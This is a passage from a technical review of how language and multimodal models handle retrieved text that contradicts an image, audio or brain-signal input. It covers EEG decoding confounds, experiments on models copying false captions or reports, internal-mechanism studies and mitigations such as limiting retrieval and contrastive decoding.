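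They then recorded new EEGs in which the 40 kinds of object appeared in random order, and accuracy fell to chance. When they gave every picture in a block of these mixed recordings the same arbitrary label, whatever it showed, accuracy again rose far above chance. It was nearly perfect for some classifiers when the slow frequencies were present. The pictures in a block had only their timing in common, so the classifiers must have recognised the block.

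Palazzo and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, accept that slow drift inflated the first results. But when they kept only fast activity, between 55 and 95 cycles per second, a newer classifier still identified 48.8% of the objects. They also used it to classify EEG recorded during the blank screens between blocks. If it relied on drift, it should often have chosen the kind of object shown just before or after. It did so 8.1% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

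They blame the other group's results on recording sessions of more than 23 minutes without a reported break, arguing that people would have stopped paying attention. The original sessions lasted about four minutes.

The test with blank screens is useful but not decisive, because a classifier trained only on people looking at photographs might behave unpredictably when the screen is blank, even if it normally relies on drift. More importantly, when Palazzo and colleagues showed the objects in random order themselves, the same classifier identified only 2.8% of them, again about chance. They think that switching rapidly between kinds of object suppresses the brain's response to each picture. That may be true, but in these experiments neither group could identify the objects once their order was no longer a clue.

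*Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues) argues that the newer classifier does not solve the problem. *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs* (Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind, 2023) repeated the analysis on a large new dataset without the block problem. Some methods did better than chance, but the one from Palazzo's group did not. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) call that evaluation ineffective and unfair in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*. Because some methods beat chance, recognition from randomly ordered pictures may be possible, but Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues concluded from their own attempt in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that it has strong limits.

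SYNAPSE uses the 2017 recordings and the type of encoder that Palazzo and colleagues defend, with the same fast frequencies. If the encoder partly recognises blocks, the training recordings closest to a new one will tend to come from the same 25-second block. Their captions will then describe the right kind of object because of when the recordings were made, and the system will fail when a person looks at things in an unpredictable order. The comparisons between prompts are less affected, because every version except the randomised one started with words from the same encoder. They still show how language models handle noisy words, captions and facts, wherever the words came from.

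### Writing from retrieved sentences

Other researchers, including Collautti, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs*, use retrieval to recover sentences that a person was reading. Their program relies on retrieval alone. It finds the three training recordings most similar to a new EEG recording and gives the corresponding sentences to Llama-3-8B, with instructions to write one sentence with the same meaning. Llama gets no words from the EEG, no facts and no object label. The retrieval store excludes the test sentences, so Llama can only summarise three sentences that the person was not reading.

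The researchers scored each result by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the correct sentence. The average similarity was 0.181, compared with 0.139 when they scrambled the EEG in time and assigned it to sentences at random. The difference was statistically significant for the nine participants as a group, but for only four of them individually.

One of the best-scoring examples, at 0.551, shows that such a score is weak evidence of faithfulness. The person read that Huxley was born in Godalming, Surrey. The system wrote about a man born in "Litchfield, England", who went to school there and later studied medicine in Edinburgh. Both texts describe a birth in England, but the system got the town wrong and added the education.

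The improvement over scrambled EEG may also have come from the system recognising which of two ZuCo reading tasks the person was doing. The sentences were the same mix of film reviews and Wikipedia text that Jo and colleagues used. In all four published examples, including one that the researchers present as a failure, the system correctly wrote about either a film or a person's life, which it could do just by recognising the task. If the tasks took place in separate blocks, slow drift in the EEG signal might be enough to tell them apart. The scrambled control can't rule this out, because assigning recordings at random destroys that clue too. Swapping real recordings within the same task would be a better test.

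*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model both words and retrieved sentences. An encoder picks five words from a list of 100, and the program uses them to find five similar sentences in the training data. A wrong word can therefore bring in text that supports it, as in the pizza example. Llama-2-7B-Chat then reasons step by step about how the words might fit together and writes a sentence. The researchers measured how often the correct sentence was among the five of 200 candidates closest to the output.

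| Version | Correct sentence in the top five |
|---|---|
| Words only | 38.2% |
| With retrieved sentences | 48.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 52.3% |
| With both | 67.6% |
| With both, but random words | 12.3% |
| With both, but words from other sentences | 15.7% |

Retrieval alone gained 10.5 points and reasoning alone gained 14.1, but together they gained 29.4. They seem to complement each other, unlike the exemplars and facts in SYNAPSE, which mostly substituted for each other. The comparison is imperfect because the paper describes the retrieval-only version as working without a language model.

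The last two rows change the words that the system starts from, so they test the encoder's contribution better than SYNAPSE's randomised prompt does. They suggest that the words carry information about the particular sentence. (Pure guessing would put the correct sentence in the top five 2.5% of the time. The paper gives 0.5%, which is the chance of ranking it first.)

One example raises doubts about what the full system is doing. From the words "become" and "university", it wrote the exact sentence the person had read, about a man who rediscovered the Bible in prison, learned Greek and studied theology at Oxford. Two words aren't enough to infer those details, so the sentence, or something very close to it, was almost certainly in the retrieved text or the language model's memory, although Yang and colleagues report that the training and test sentences did not overlap. If this happened often,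 the 67.6% partly measures how well a few words can pick out a sentence the system already has, which is much easier than describing something new.

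## What do models do when retrieved text contradicts the signal?

The language models in the brain-recording experiments received no photograph, so they could not check a retrieved caption against it. A model that receives the signal itself could detect a wrong caption. To test whether it does, researchers usually write the false text themselves, because with ordinary retrieved text they would first have to find the errors. They also tend to ask questions instead of requesting descriptions, because a one-word answer is easy to score.

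### A false document beside a clear photograph

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, asked four open models 2,000 questions about objects ("What animal is shown in the image?"), colours and positions in COCO photographs. The prompt also contained a document, usually a human-written caption of the photograph that mentions the answer. To make a false document, they changed only the answer, replacing it with a close alternative such as another animal that often appears in similar pictures, a neighbouring colour, or "under" in place of "on".

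The false documents resemble the close but wrong results that a search returns. In the prompt, the researchers labelled them only as "retrieved documents" and did not claim that they described the photograph. The researchers also tested a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, correct document | Accuracy, false document | Correct answers abandoned for the false claim |
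|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8B | 92.7% | 54% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 94.2% | 44% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 93.9% | 32% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave, 0.5B | 92.5% | 24% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8% | 60.2% | 34.1% |

The three larger open models ran in compressed form, so their scores may be slightly off. But Gemini also followed the false document in about a third of its answers, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

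Some of these errors are understandable. The paper's figures imply that the open models answer only about 68% to 75% of the questions correctly from the photograph alone, so the correct document must have supplied some of the answers they later abandoned. But LLaVA-1.6 abandoned correct answers to about 59% of all the questions, and it would have got only about 25% wrong from the photograph alone. It therefore followed the false document on at least a third of the questions when it could have answered correctly without any document. The same calculation for InternVL3 gives a minimum of only 5%, so it may mostly have followed the false document when it couldn't make out the answer in the photograph.

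Real searches usually return several texts. In another test, the researchers kept the correct document in the prompt and added false ones.

| Model | No false documents | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 92.7% | 81.2% | 69.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94.2% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.9% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 92.5% | 70.1% | 38.1% | 20.2% |

With one false document beside the correct one, the models did about as well as with the photograph alone, or better. With five false documents, all four models did worse than with the photograph alone. Nearly all the wrong answers repeated a claim from one of the documents.

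### Following the text or preferring a word?

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, the document mentions a dog and the model answers "dog". It may be following the document, but it may also tend to answer "dog" whenever it is unsure. To tell these apart, Basavaraj and Chandel paired the questions. This question would be paired with one whose photograph shows a dog and whose document mentions a cat. A model that follows the document will answer "dog" and then "cat", one that follows the photograph will answer "cat" and then "dog", and one that defaults to one word will give the same answer twice.

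| Model | Followed the text both times | Followed the photograph both times | Gave the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 56% | 16% | 28% |

When a model gives the same answer twice, one of them agrees with the document by coincidence. A test without pairs would count that answer as following the text and overstate how often models follow it. The pairs also show that InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL follow the photograph far more consistently than they follow the text.

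### How much should a document count?

A model can lose accuracy even when it weighs its evidence well. If the photograph is too blurred to make out, for example, following the document is sensible. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compare the models with an ideal observer, a standard from research on how people combine sight and touch.

The standard uses log-odds. If the photograph makes "cat" nine times as likely as "dog", the odds are nine to one and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. Under Bayes' rule, the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their log-odds add. The researchers gave the models the photograph's answer and the document's claim as two options and measured the log-odds with the photograph alone ($L_I$), with the document and a blank grey image ($L_T$), and with both ($L_{IT}$). From each they subtracted the log-odds with neither, which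 removes any general preference for one of the words. They then estimated the weights in

$$L_{IT}=w_I\,L_I+w_T\,L_T$$

For an ideal observer, both weights are 1.

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Suppose the photograph gives evidence of 2.2 for "cat" and the document gives evidence of 2.0 for "dog". An ideal observer subtracts one from the other, which leaves 0.2 in favour of "cat", or a probability of about 55%. With LLaVA-1.6's weights, the photograph contributes 0.63 × 2.2 = 1.39 and the document contributes 0.78 × 2.0 = 1.56. The difference is now 0.17 in favour of "dog", so the model wrongly picks "dog" even though its evidence favours "cat" before weighting.

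InternVL3 can make the opposite mistake of giving text too little weight. If the photograph's evidence for "cat" is 2.0 and the document's evidence for "dog" is 2.2, the model should choose "dog". Its weights reduce these values to 1.80 and 1.34, so it chooses "cat". Underweighting text helps in a test where every document is false, but it can cause errors when the document is right and the photograph is poor.

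In the experiments with blurred photographs, the four models answered 95% to 97% of the questions correctly when given a heavily blurred photograph and a correct document. They would have answered only about 44% to 50% correctly from the blurred photograph alone. A check that compares answers with and without documents therefore has to account for how readable the image is.

Simple addition accounts for only 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' combined log-odds, so the weights describe an average tendency, not a rule the models apply to every question. The standard also tests only whether a model is consistent with its own judgements, so a model that follows any document far too readily when it has no picture could still have perfect weights.

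The ideal weights also assume that the image and the text are independent sources, which often isn't true of exemplars. If the search encoder mistakes a shadow on an X-ray for a lesion, the search may well return reports of lesions. Like the related wrong words in the pizza example, these reports all result from one mistake, so they aren't independent evidence about the shadow. A rational reader would give the text a weight well below 1 here.

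### Which models follow the text?

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote a false description that pointed to a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. Results varied greatly between models, and the table shows those for everyday photographs.

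| Model | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Text preference covers only questions where the model gives one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. If $p_T$ is the share of these questions on which it gives the text's answer when it has both, and $p_I$ the share on which it gives the image's answer, then

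$$\text{text preference}=\frac{p_T}{p_T+p_I}$$

The text preference measure leaves out answers that match neither source, which probably helps explain why Qwen2-VL lost almost 35 percentage points of accuracy even though its text preference was fairly low.

The false text hardly affected Claude Sonnet, while the cheaper Claude Haiku lost about half its accuracy. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed the false text less often than smaller ones, but even the largest followed it about two-thirds of the time. All these models are now old, and the Gemini result is a better guide to current ones.

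The models tended to follow the image when they had high confidence in it and low confidence in the text, and to follow the text when the reverse was true. An ideal observer would do the same, but would give the text less weight than the LLaVA models do.

Some models favour the image even when asked about the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked four models either what was in the picture or what the caption said. When asked about the caption, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the picture.

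The same model can also follow the caption more often with some pictures than with others. When Hua and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL about the picture, it was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs, but only 31.4% on CIFAR-100, where it usually gave the caption's answer. CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the model may have had little visual evidence to weigh against the caption.

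### Which false texts do the most harm?

Irrelevant text does little harm in most of these experiments, but text that merely looks relevant is riskier. Deng and colleagues searched a collection of passages using the question itself, so the results matched its wording but had nothing to do with the picture. The better the match, the more often the models followed the passage. This is a problem for retrieval because searches are designed to return text that looks relevant.

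Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, distinguished several kinds of unreliable text in multiple-choice questions. In one example, a photograph shows boys building sandcastles, and the options include "building castles", "tunneling", "fighting" and "eating". The most harmful kind hints at a wrong option without naming it, as in "Two boys are wrestling and shoving each other in the sand." Another kind contradicts the picture without supporting any option. The table shows accuracy on science questions with pictures.

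| Text in the prompt | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | InternVL3.5, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 81.3% | 89.9% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| Unrelated | 74.9% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Contradicts the picture, supports no option | 75.1% | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Contradicts the picture, hints at a wrong option | 49.3% | 37.3% | 35.9% |

Plain contradiction had almost no effect, but a hint at a particular wrong answer cut accuracy by more than half in the two larger models. Without text, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL did better than the 3B version, but with the misleading hint it did worse. A more capable model may be better at working out which option the hint supports.

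The comparison isn't entirely fair, because on the science questions the hints averaged about 53 tokens and the plain contradictions only six. The lengths were closer on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, where hints averaged about 13 tokens and plain contradictions six. Hints still lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 85.2% to 66.3%, while plain contradictions lowered it only to 84.8%. Hints therefore probably do lower accuracy more than plain contradictions, but the science questions may exaggerate the difference.

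Plainly contradictory text may also be harmless only because the test is multiple choice. If the text says that the boys are flying a kite and "flying a kite" is not an option, the model can't choose it. A model that writes its own description could repeat the false claim.

### Sounds and X-rays

Models that take audio input can depend even more on text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, tested seven of them on sound clips paired with descriptions written by GPT-4o. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat was right 87.8% of the time from the audio alone, but only 1.7% with a false description added. An unrelated description barely changed its overall accuracy (87.9%). The model most resistant to false descriptions, Audio-Flamingo2, fell from 68.0% to 35.3% when given one.

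The prompt warned that the descriptions might be inaccurate, but the false ones contradicted the correct answer, so a model could get the answer wrong just by copying them. For example, when the question was whether people were speaking, a false description said "There are no people speaking." In two models examined more closely, confidence stayed about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, so low confidence would not have revealed the errors.

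When the task was to recognise a speaker's emotion, a false description reduced the accuracy of six of the seven models to 0.1% or less. But all seven had scored only 25% to 50% from the audio alone, so some reliance on the description was reasonable. Such reliance is harder to justify in Qwen-Audio-Chat's results on everyday sounds, because the model could usually answer those questions from the audio alone.

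Medical models show a similar pattern. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays with misleading material in the prompt. When given a preliminary note rewritten to suggest the wrong finding, the models changed 78.1% of the decisions they had got right from the X-ray alone, and 85.3% of the changed decisions matched the note. When given another patient's earlier X-ray, they changed 35.7% of the correct decisions, but only 18.0% of those changes matched the finding it suggested.

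Misleading images therefore confused the models, while misleading text led them to a particular wrong answer. In an exemplar that pairs an X-ray with its report, the report is probably the riskier part. A preliminary note is presented as being about the patient, so there is more reason to believe it than a report clearly labelled as someone else's. But a label may not be enough, since Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* that even irrelevant reports heavily influenced decisions about chest X-rays.

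Some medical models also make little use of the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One model answered "Yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label. A medical model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the X-ray. If a model gets so little from the image, it has little evidence for rejecting a false report.

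### From answers to descriptions

Nearly all these experiments require only a short answer, so the results may not apply directly to descriptions. Unlike "Describe this image", a question such as "What animal is shown?" directs the model to the disputed detail. A model writing a description can also leave the detail out or include both versions. One model, for example, combined a car and a mug by describing a convertible with a mug on its dashboard.

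The number of false claims in the retrieved text also matters. Suppose a retrieved report contains five false claims and a model has a 10% chance of repeating each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the description contains at least one of them is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. A model that looks fairly reliable when it answers single questions could therefore write many unfaithful reports.

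The direct evidence on free description comes mainly from the exemplar experiments with LLaVA-1.5 and SmallCap. These experiments show that models copy false text, but not how much weight a model gives the text and the image.

A sentence-completion test comes a little closer to this question. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph and a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The photograph shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball, but the rest of the sentence makes "volleyball" the likelier word, so a model may write it despite the picture.

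The researchers then asked separate questions about each photograph. When Gemma 3 4B wrote the wrong word that the sentence suggested, it still recognised the correct activity or object 92.9% of the time and linked that activity or object to the right people or things 87.5% of the time. But it rejected false combinations, such as women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% when the picture led it to correct its first guess. These are associations, so they don't prove that failing to reject the false combination caused the error, but they do show that a model can correctly answer that a picture shows soccer and still write "volleyball".

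The misleading text in this test was the sentence itself, not a retrieved document. A partly written description puts similar pressure on a model, because each new word has to fit the words before it. If the model copies "a cat" from an exemplar, the next few words are likely to be about the cat.

### What happens inside the model

A model that follows retrieved text over the signal may have lost the signal's information before it answers. To test this, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover that information from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Finding out whether it does requires changing those activations and checking whether the answer changes.

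The correlational evidence suggests that models usually retain information about the signal even when the text contradicts it. In all four models that Hua and colleagues studied, probes could identify both the object in the picture and the one in the caption with high accuracy after the early layers. Another probe could detect whether the two agreed, with nearly perfect accuracy by the last layers. In Qwen2-Audio, Wang and colleagues' classifier distinguished true from false descriptions with up to 98.0% accuracy, although it may partly have learned differences in how GPT-4o worded them.

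Hua and colleagues also grouped the models' internal representations by similarity. The groups sometimes matched the pictures and sometimes the captions. The better they matched the source the question asked about, the more accurate the answers were (a correlation of 0.94). When Qwen2.5-VL failed on CIFAR-100, the groups matched the captions even though the question was about the picture.

The models may also attend less to the image when they follow the text. Basavaraj and Chandel measured the share of attention that went to the image and found that a low share was associated with following the document in all four models. However, in three of the models this share rose slightly when the document was false. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion from these patterns.

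Hua and colleagues looked for causal evidence by multiplying the output of one *attention head* at a time by ten in Qwen2.5-VL. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of the input to another. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly about the picture or the caption.

| Change | CIFAR-10, asked about the picture | Pascal VOC, asked about the picture | Pascal VOC, asked about the caption |
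|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| "Router" head × 10 | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head × 10 | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head × 10 | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The image head promotes the picture's answer whatever the question, and the caption head likewise promotes the caption's answer. The router head promotes the answer from whichever source the question asks about, which would be more useful in practice. Changing this head is only a partial solution, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures remained below 50%, and on a set of bird pictures the same change lowered accuracy on captions from 78.1% to 73.2%.

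Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, made a larger change to two audio models. They identified the components that mattered most for processing text and replaced their activity with average values. In each test, a spoken sentence contradicted a written one, for example "Open stations are shown in normal font" against "Closed stations are shown in normal font." When the sentences differed in an adjective, replacing the text components' activity raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the audio from 0.33 to 0.82. Replacing the audio components' activity lowered it to 0.13.

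This is causal evidence that the model retains usable information about the audio and that processing the text keeps that information from determining the answer. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. But the share would also rise if the text merely outweighed the audio, so the experiment doesn't clearly establish suppression.

They also tried strengthening the audio's influence without damaging the text components. They took the model's representation of the audio from a late layer and inserted it into an earlier one during a second run. The average share of answers that followed the audio rose from 0.35 to 0.46 across two models and eight languages.

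The order of the inputs can also affect how often a model follows the text, and the safer order evidently differs between models. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when it came after the audio, but only about half the time when it came first. Deng and colleagues found that Phi3.5, an image model, instead followed the text more when it came before the picture.

It is less clear why many models favour text to begin with. Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in training data. They derive an upper limit on a model's expected error for each type of data. If $N$ is the number of text-only training examples and $M$ the number that also include images, the limit for image tasks contains the term

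$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ reflects how poorly one type of data prepares the model for the other. For text tasks, the fraction is $M/(N+M)$. With nine times as much text-only data, the terms are 0.9$\varepsilon$ and 0.1$\varepsilon$, so the model may handle text more reliably. This is a plausible argument, but it rests on simplifying assumptions, and a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error is higher.

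Models sometimes favour a picture over what they learned from text. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models gave the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time, often reporting the colour in the picture instead. Switching off a small group of attention heads, less than 5% of the total, changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers from memory to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the picture itself, the same intervention affected at most 7.5% of answers. This is causal evidence that answers from memory depend on a few specialised heads, while answers from the picture mostly do not.

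In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found something similar with pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Adjusting a few dozen attention heads, mostly in the final layers, could shift a model's answer towards either the picture or common sense.

A model that follows a picture over its memory may not follow the picture over retrieved text. It may be favoring whatever is in the prompt, which includes the retrieved text as well as the picture. Overriding common-sense assumptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore a false exemplar.

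Researchers have mostly tested these interventions on short answers, but *Process then Retrieve* (2026) offers some causal evidence on free description. The researchers switched off the attention heads that contributed most to processing the image. With ten heads off, the captions became measurably worse. With 50 off, the model relied heavily on generic language. If its prompt had also contained retrieved captions, it might well have relied on those instead, as SmallCap did when it was given blanked-out images.

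## What keeps retrieved text from overriding the signal?

The easiest precaution is to warn the model in the prompt that the retrieved text may be wrong. Deng and colleagues did this, as did Wang and colleagues in their audio experiments, but many models still followed the false text. Le and colleagues point to earlier tests in which no change to the prompt worked consistently across models. Other remedies keep doubtful text out of the prompt, reduce its influence while the model writes, or check the finished description for its claims.

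### Retrieving less

Every extra report in the prompt may bring in another false claim, so one option is to retrieve fewer. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *RULE*, chose the number by testing it. For each candidate number of reports, their program measures a medical model's error rate on a set of validation questions, then checks whether the true rate is likely to be below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 30% and the model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If its true error rate were 30%, it would do this well less than 2% of the time, so that number of reports is probably safe. (The program also corrects for testing several numbers.)

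The table shows LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about two collections of chest X-rays and one of eye images. The last two rows add the training described below.

| Version | IU-Xray (chest) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) | Harvard-FairVLMed (eye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 75.8% | 63.0% |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| Tested number of reports | 78.6% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
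| Plain retrieval, with training | 84.1% | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| Tested number, with training | 87.8% | 83.9% | 87.1% |

Plain retrieval lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR by eight points. Choosing carefully how many texts to retrieve recovered the loss, but accuracy was barely higher than with no retrieval. The method also uses the same number for a whole collection, so it can't adjust for a patient whose nearest neighbours are misleading.

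Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MMed-RAG*, let the number vary from image to image. If $S_i$ is the similarity score of the report ranked $i$, the program computes

$$u_i=\log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

and discards everything after the first large drop. With scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.50, the drops are 0.03 and 0.44, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep the first two reports. (These numbers are invented.) On the average of three scores for yes-or-no questions, this raised the result from 77.1 to 79.6 on IU-Xray and from 72.7 to 75.7 on the eye images, at almost no cost.

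However, the rule considers only the drop in score from one report to the next, so it would keep three reports with scores of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 even though none is a close match. It also always keeps at least one report. A minimum score would allow the program to skip retrieval altogether, but it wouldn't have helped much with the healthy chests in Idoko and colleagues' study, whose neighbours looked similar but had different diagnoses.

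A program could also skip retrieval when the model is already confident, but this makes sense only if confident answers are usually right. In Basavaraj and Chandel's harder conditions, such as blurred photographs and false documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 16 percentage points for Qwen2-VL to 30 for LLaVA-1.6. With confidence scores this unreliable, the program would often be wrong about when to skip retrieval.

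### Retrieving by region

RA-RRG showed that short phrases can replace whole reports. AR-RRG, from Zhang and colleagues, also ties each phrase to a place in the X-ray. A detector draws boxes around suspected lesions. For each box, the system finds the three most similar boxes in past X-rays, normally with the same type of lesion, and retrieves the phrases that describe them.

This only partly keeps out a neighbour's unrelated findings, because the prompt also contains another patient's whole report as a template. The next table shows the effect of each addition.

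| Version | CheXbert micro-F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected lesions only | 0.543 | 0.139 |
| Plus a template | 0.548 | 0.145 |
| Plus phrases for each lesion | 0.526 | 0.221 |
| Plus diseases inferred from similar patients | 0.582 | 0.226 |
| Plus image tokens and further training | 0.630 | 0.352 |

With the retrieved phrases, the reports matched the radiologists' more closely in detail but scored lower on naming the right diseases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retrieved wording introduced a stylistic bias.

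The inferred diseases, which come from a vote among the ten most similar patients, made up for this loss. They added 1,087 correct findings to the reports, but also 625 false ones. For effusions they added 422 correct findings and 186 false ones, but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) they added only 11 correct findings and 33 false ones.

It also added 294 correct mentions of tubes, catheters and other devices, and 167 false ones. In the paper's main example, the vote led the model to correctly report two tubes and a catheter that the detector had missed. But it did so because similar patients had such devices, and the same reasoning would add false mentions to the report of a patient without them.

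The approach depends on the detector, which is weak. Its mean average precision, a standard score for how well predicted boxes match the radiologists' boxes, is 21.2 out of 100, and the detector covers only eight findings. If it misses a lesion, no phrase is retrieved for that lesion, and if it draws a false box, the retrieved phrase seems to confirm the error. Training the detector also took 790 X-rays with hand-drawn boxes, which are expensive to make.

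### Changing the choice of each word

If doubtful text does get into the prompt, a program can still change how much it affects each word. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and words with higher scores are more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute these scores with and without the retrieved text and then exaggerate the difference. Their method is called context-aware decoding:

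$$\text{new score}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}$$

Here $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the logits for a word with and without the text, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the text more influence.

The method suits tasks where the text is the evidence. One test replaced the correct answer in each question's document with a random name and counted a response as correct if it gave that name. With the method, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. A model that followed a false caption in the same way would describe the caption instead of the picture.

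Visual contrastive decoding, which *BUZZY* (2026) describes along with its successors, favours the image instead. It compares each word's score given the original picture with its score given a distorted copy. A word that remains likely with the distorted copy probably comes from the prompt or from patterns learned in training, so the method lowers its score. The table applies both methods to a photograph of a cat with a retrieved caption that mentions a dog, using $\alpha=1$ and invented scores.

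| Scores from | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Photograph and false caption | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Distorted photograph and false caption | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "cat" despite the caption. Context-aware decoding wrongly chooses "dog" because the caption raised the score for "dog" and lowered the score for "cat", and the method doubles both changes. Visual contrastive decoding chooses "cat" by a much wider margin than ordinary decoding does.

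Visual contrastive decoding has done less well on real medical images. In the *RULE* experiments, it lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 75.5% to 69.0% on IU-Xray and from 75.8% to 70.9% on MIMIC-CXR, but raised it from 63.0% to 65.9% on the eye images. Taking the most likely word at each step did better than contrastive decoding on all three. These tests don't appear to have included retrieved reports, so they don't show how well the method resists false ones. Le and colleagues add that such methods correct for ignoring the image rather than for unreliable text, and may penalise accurate, useful text.

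Both methods run the model twice for each word. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding doubles the computation. *GRAD* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested context-aware decoding on three small models and found no improvement on questions with unanswerable or contradictory passages.

Newer versions adjust the text's influence during generation. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) starts with the scores computed without the text, then adds the change the text causes, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.25, the scores in the example would be 2.9 for "cat" and 1.3 for "dog", so "cat" would stay ahead. But if the caption were right and the photograph blurred, a weight that low could suppress the correct word.

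*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) chooses between the model's scores with and without the retrieved text. When the two sets agree, it uses the scores without the text if the model is confident and the scores with the text if the model is unsure. This stops irrelevant text from spoiling a good answer. A false caption is more likely to make the two sets disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which set is right.

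### Training a model to resist bad text

With plain retrieval, between 47% and 59% of LLaVA-Med's wrong answers in the *RULE* experiments were to questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. Xia and colleagues turned cases like these into training pairs, in which the correct answer $y_w$ is preferred to the wrong answer $y_l$ that the model gave after receiving the reports. Training then minimises

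$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

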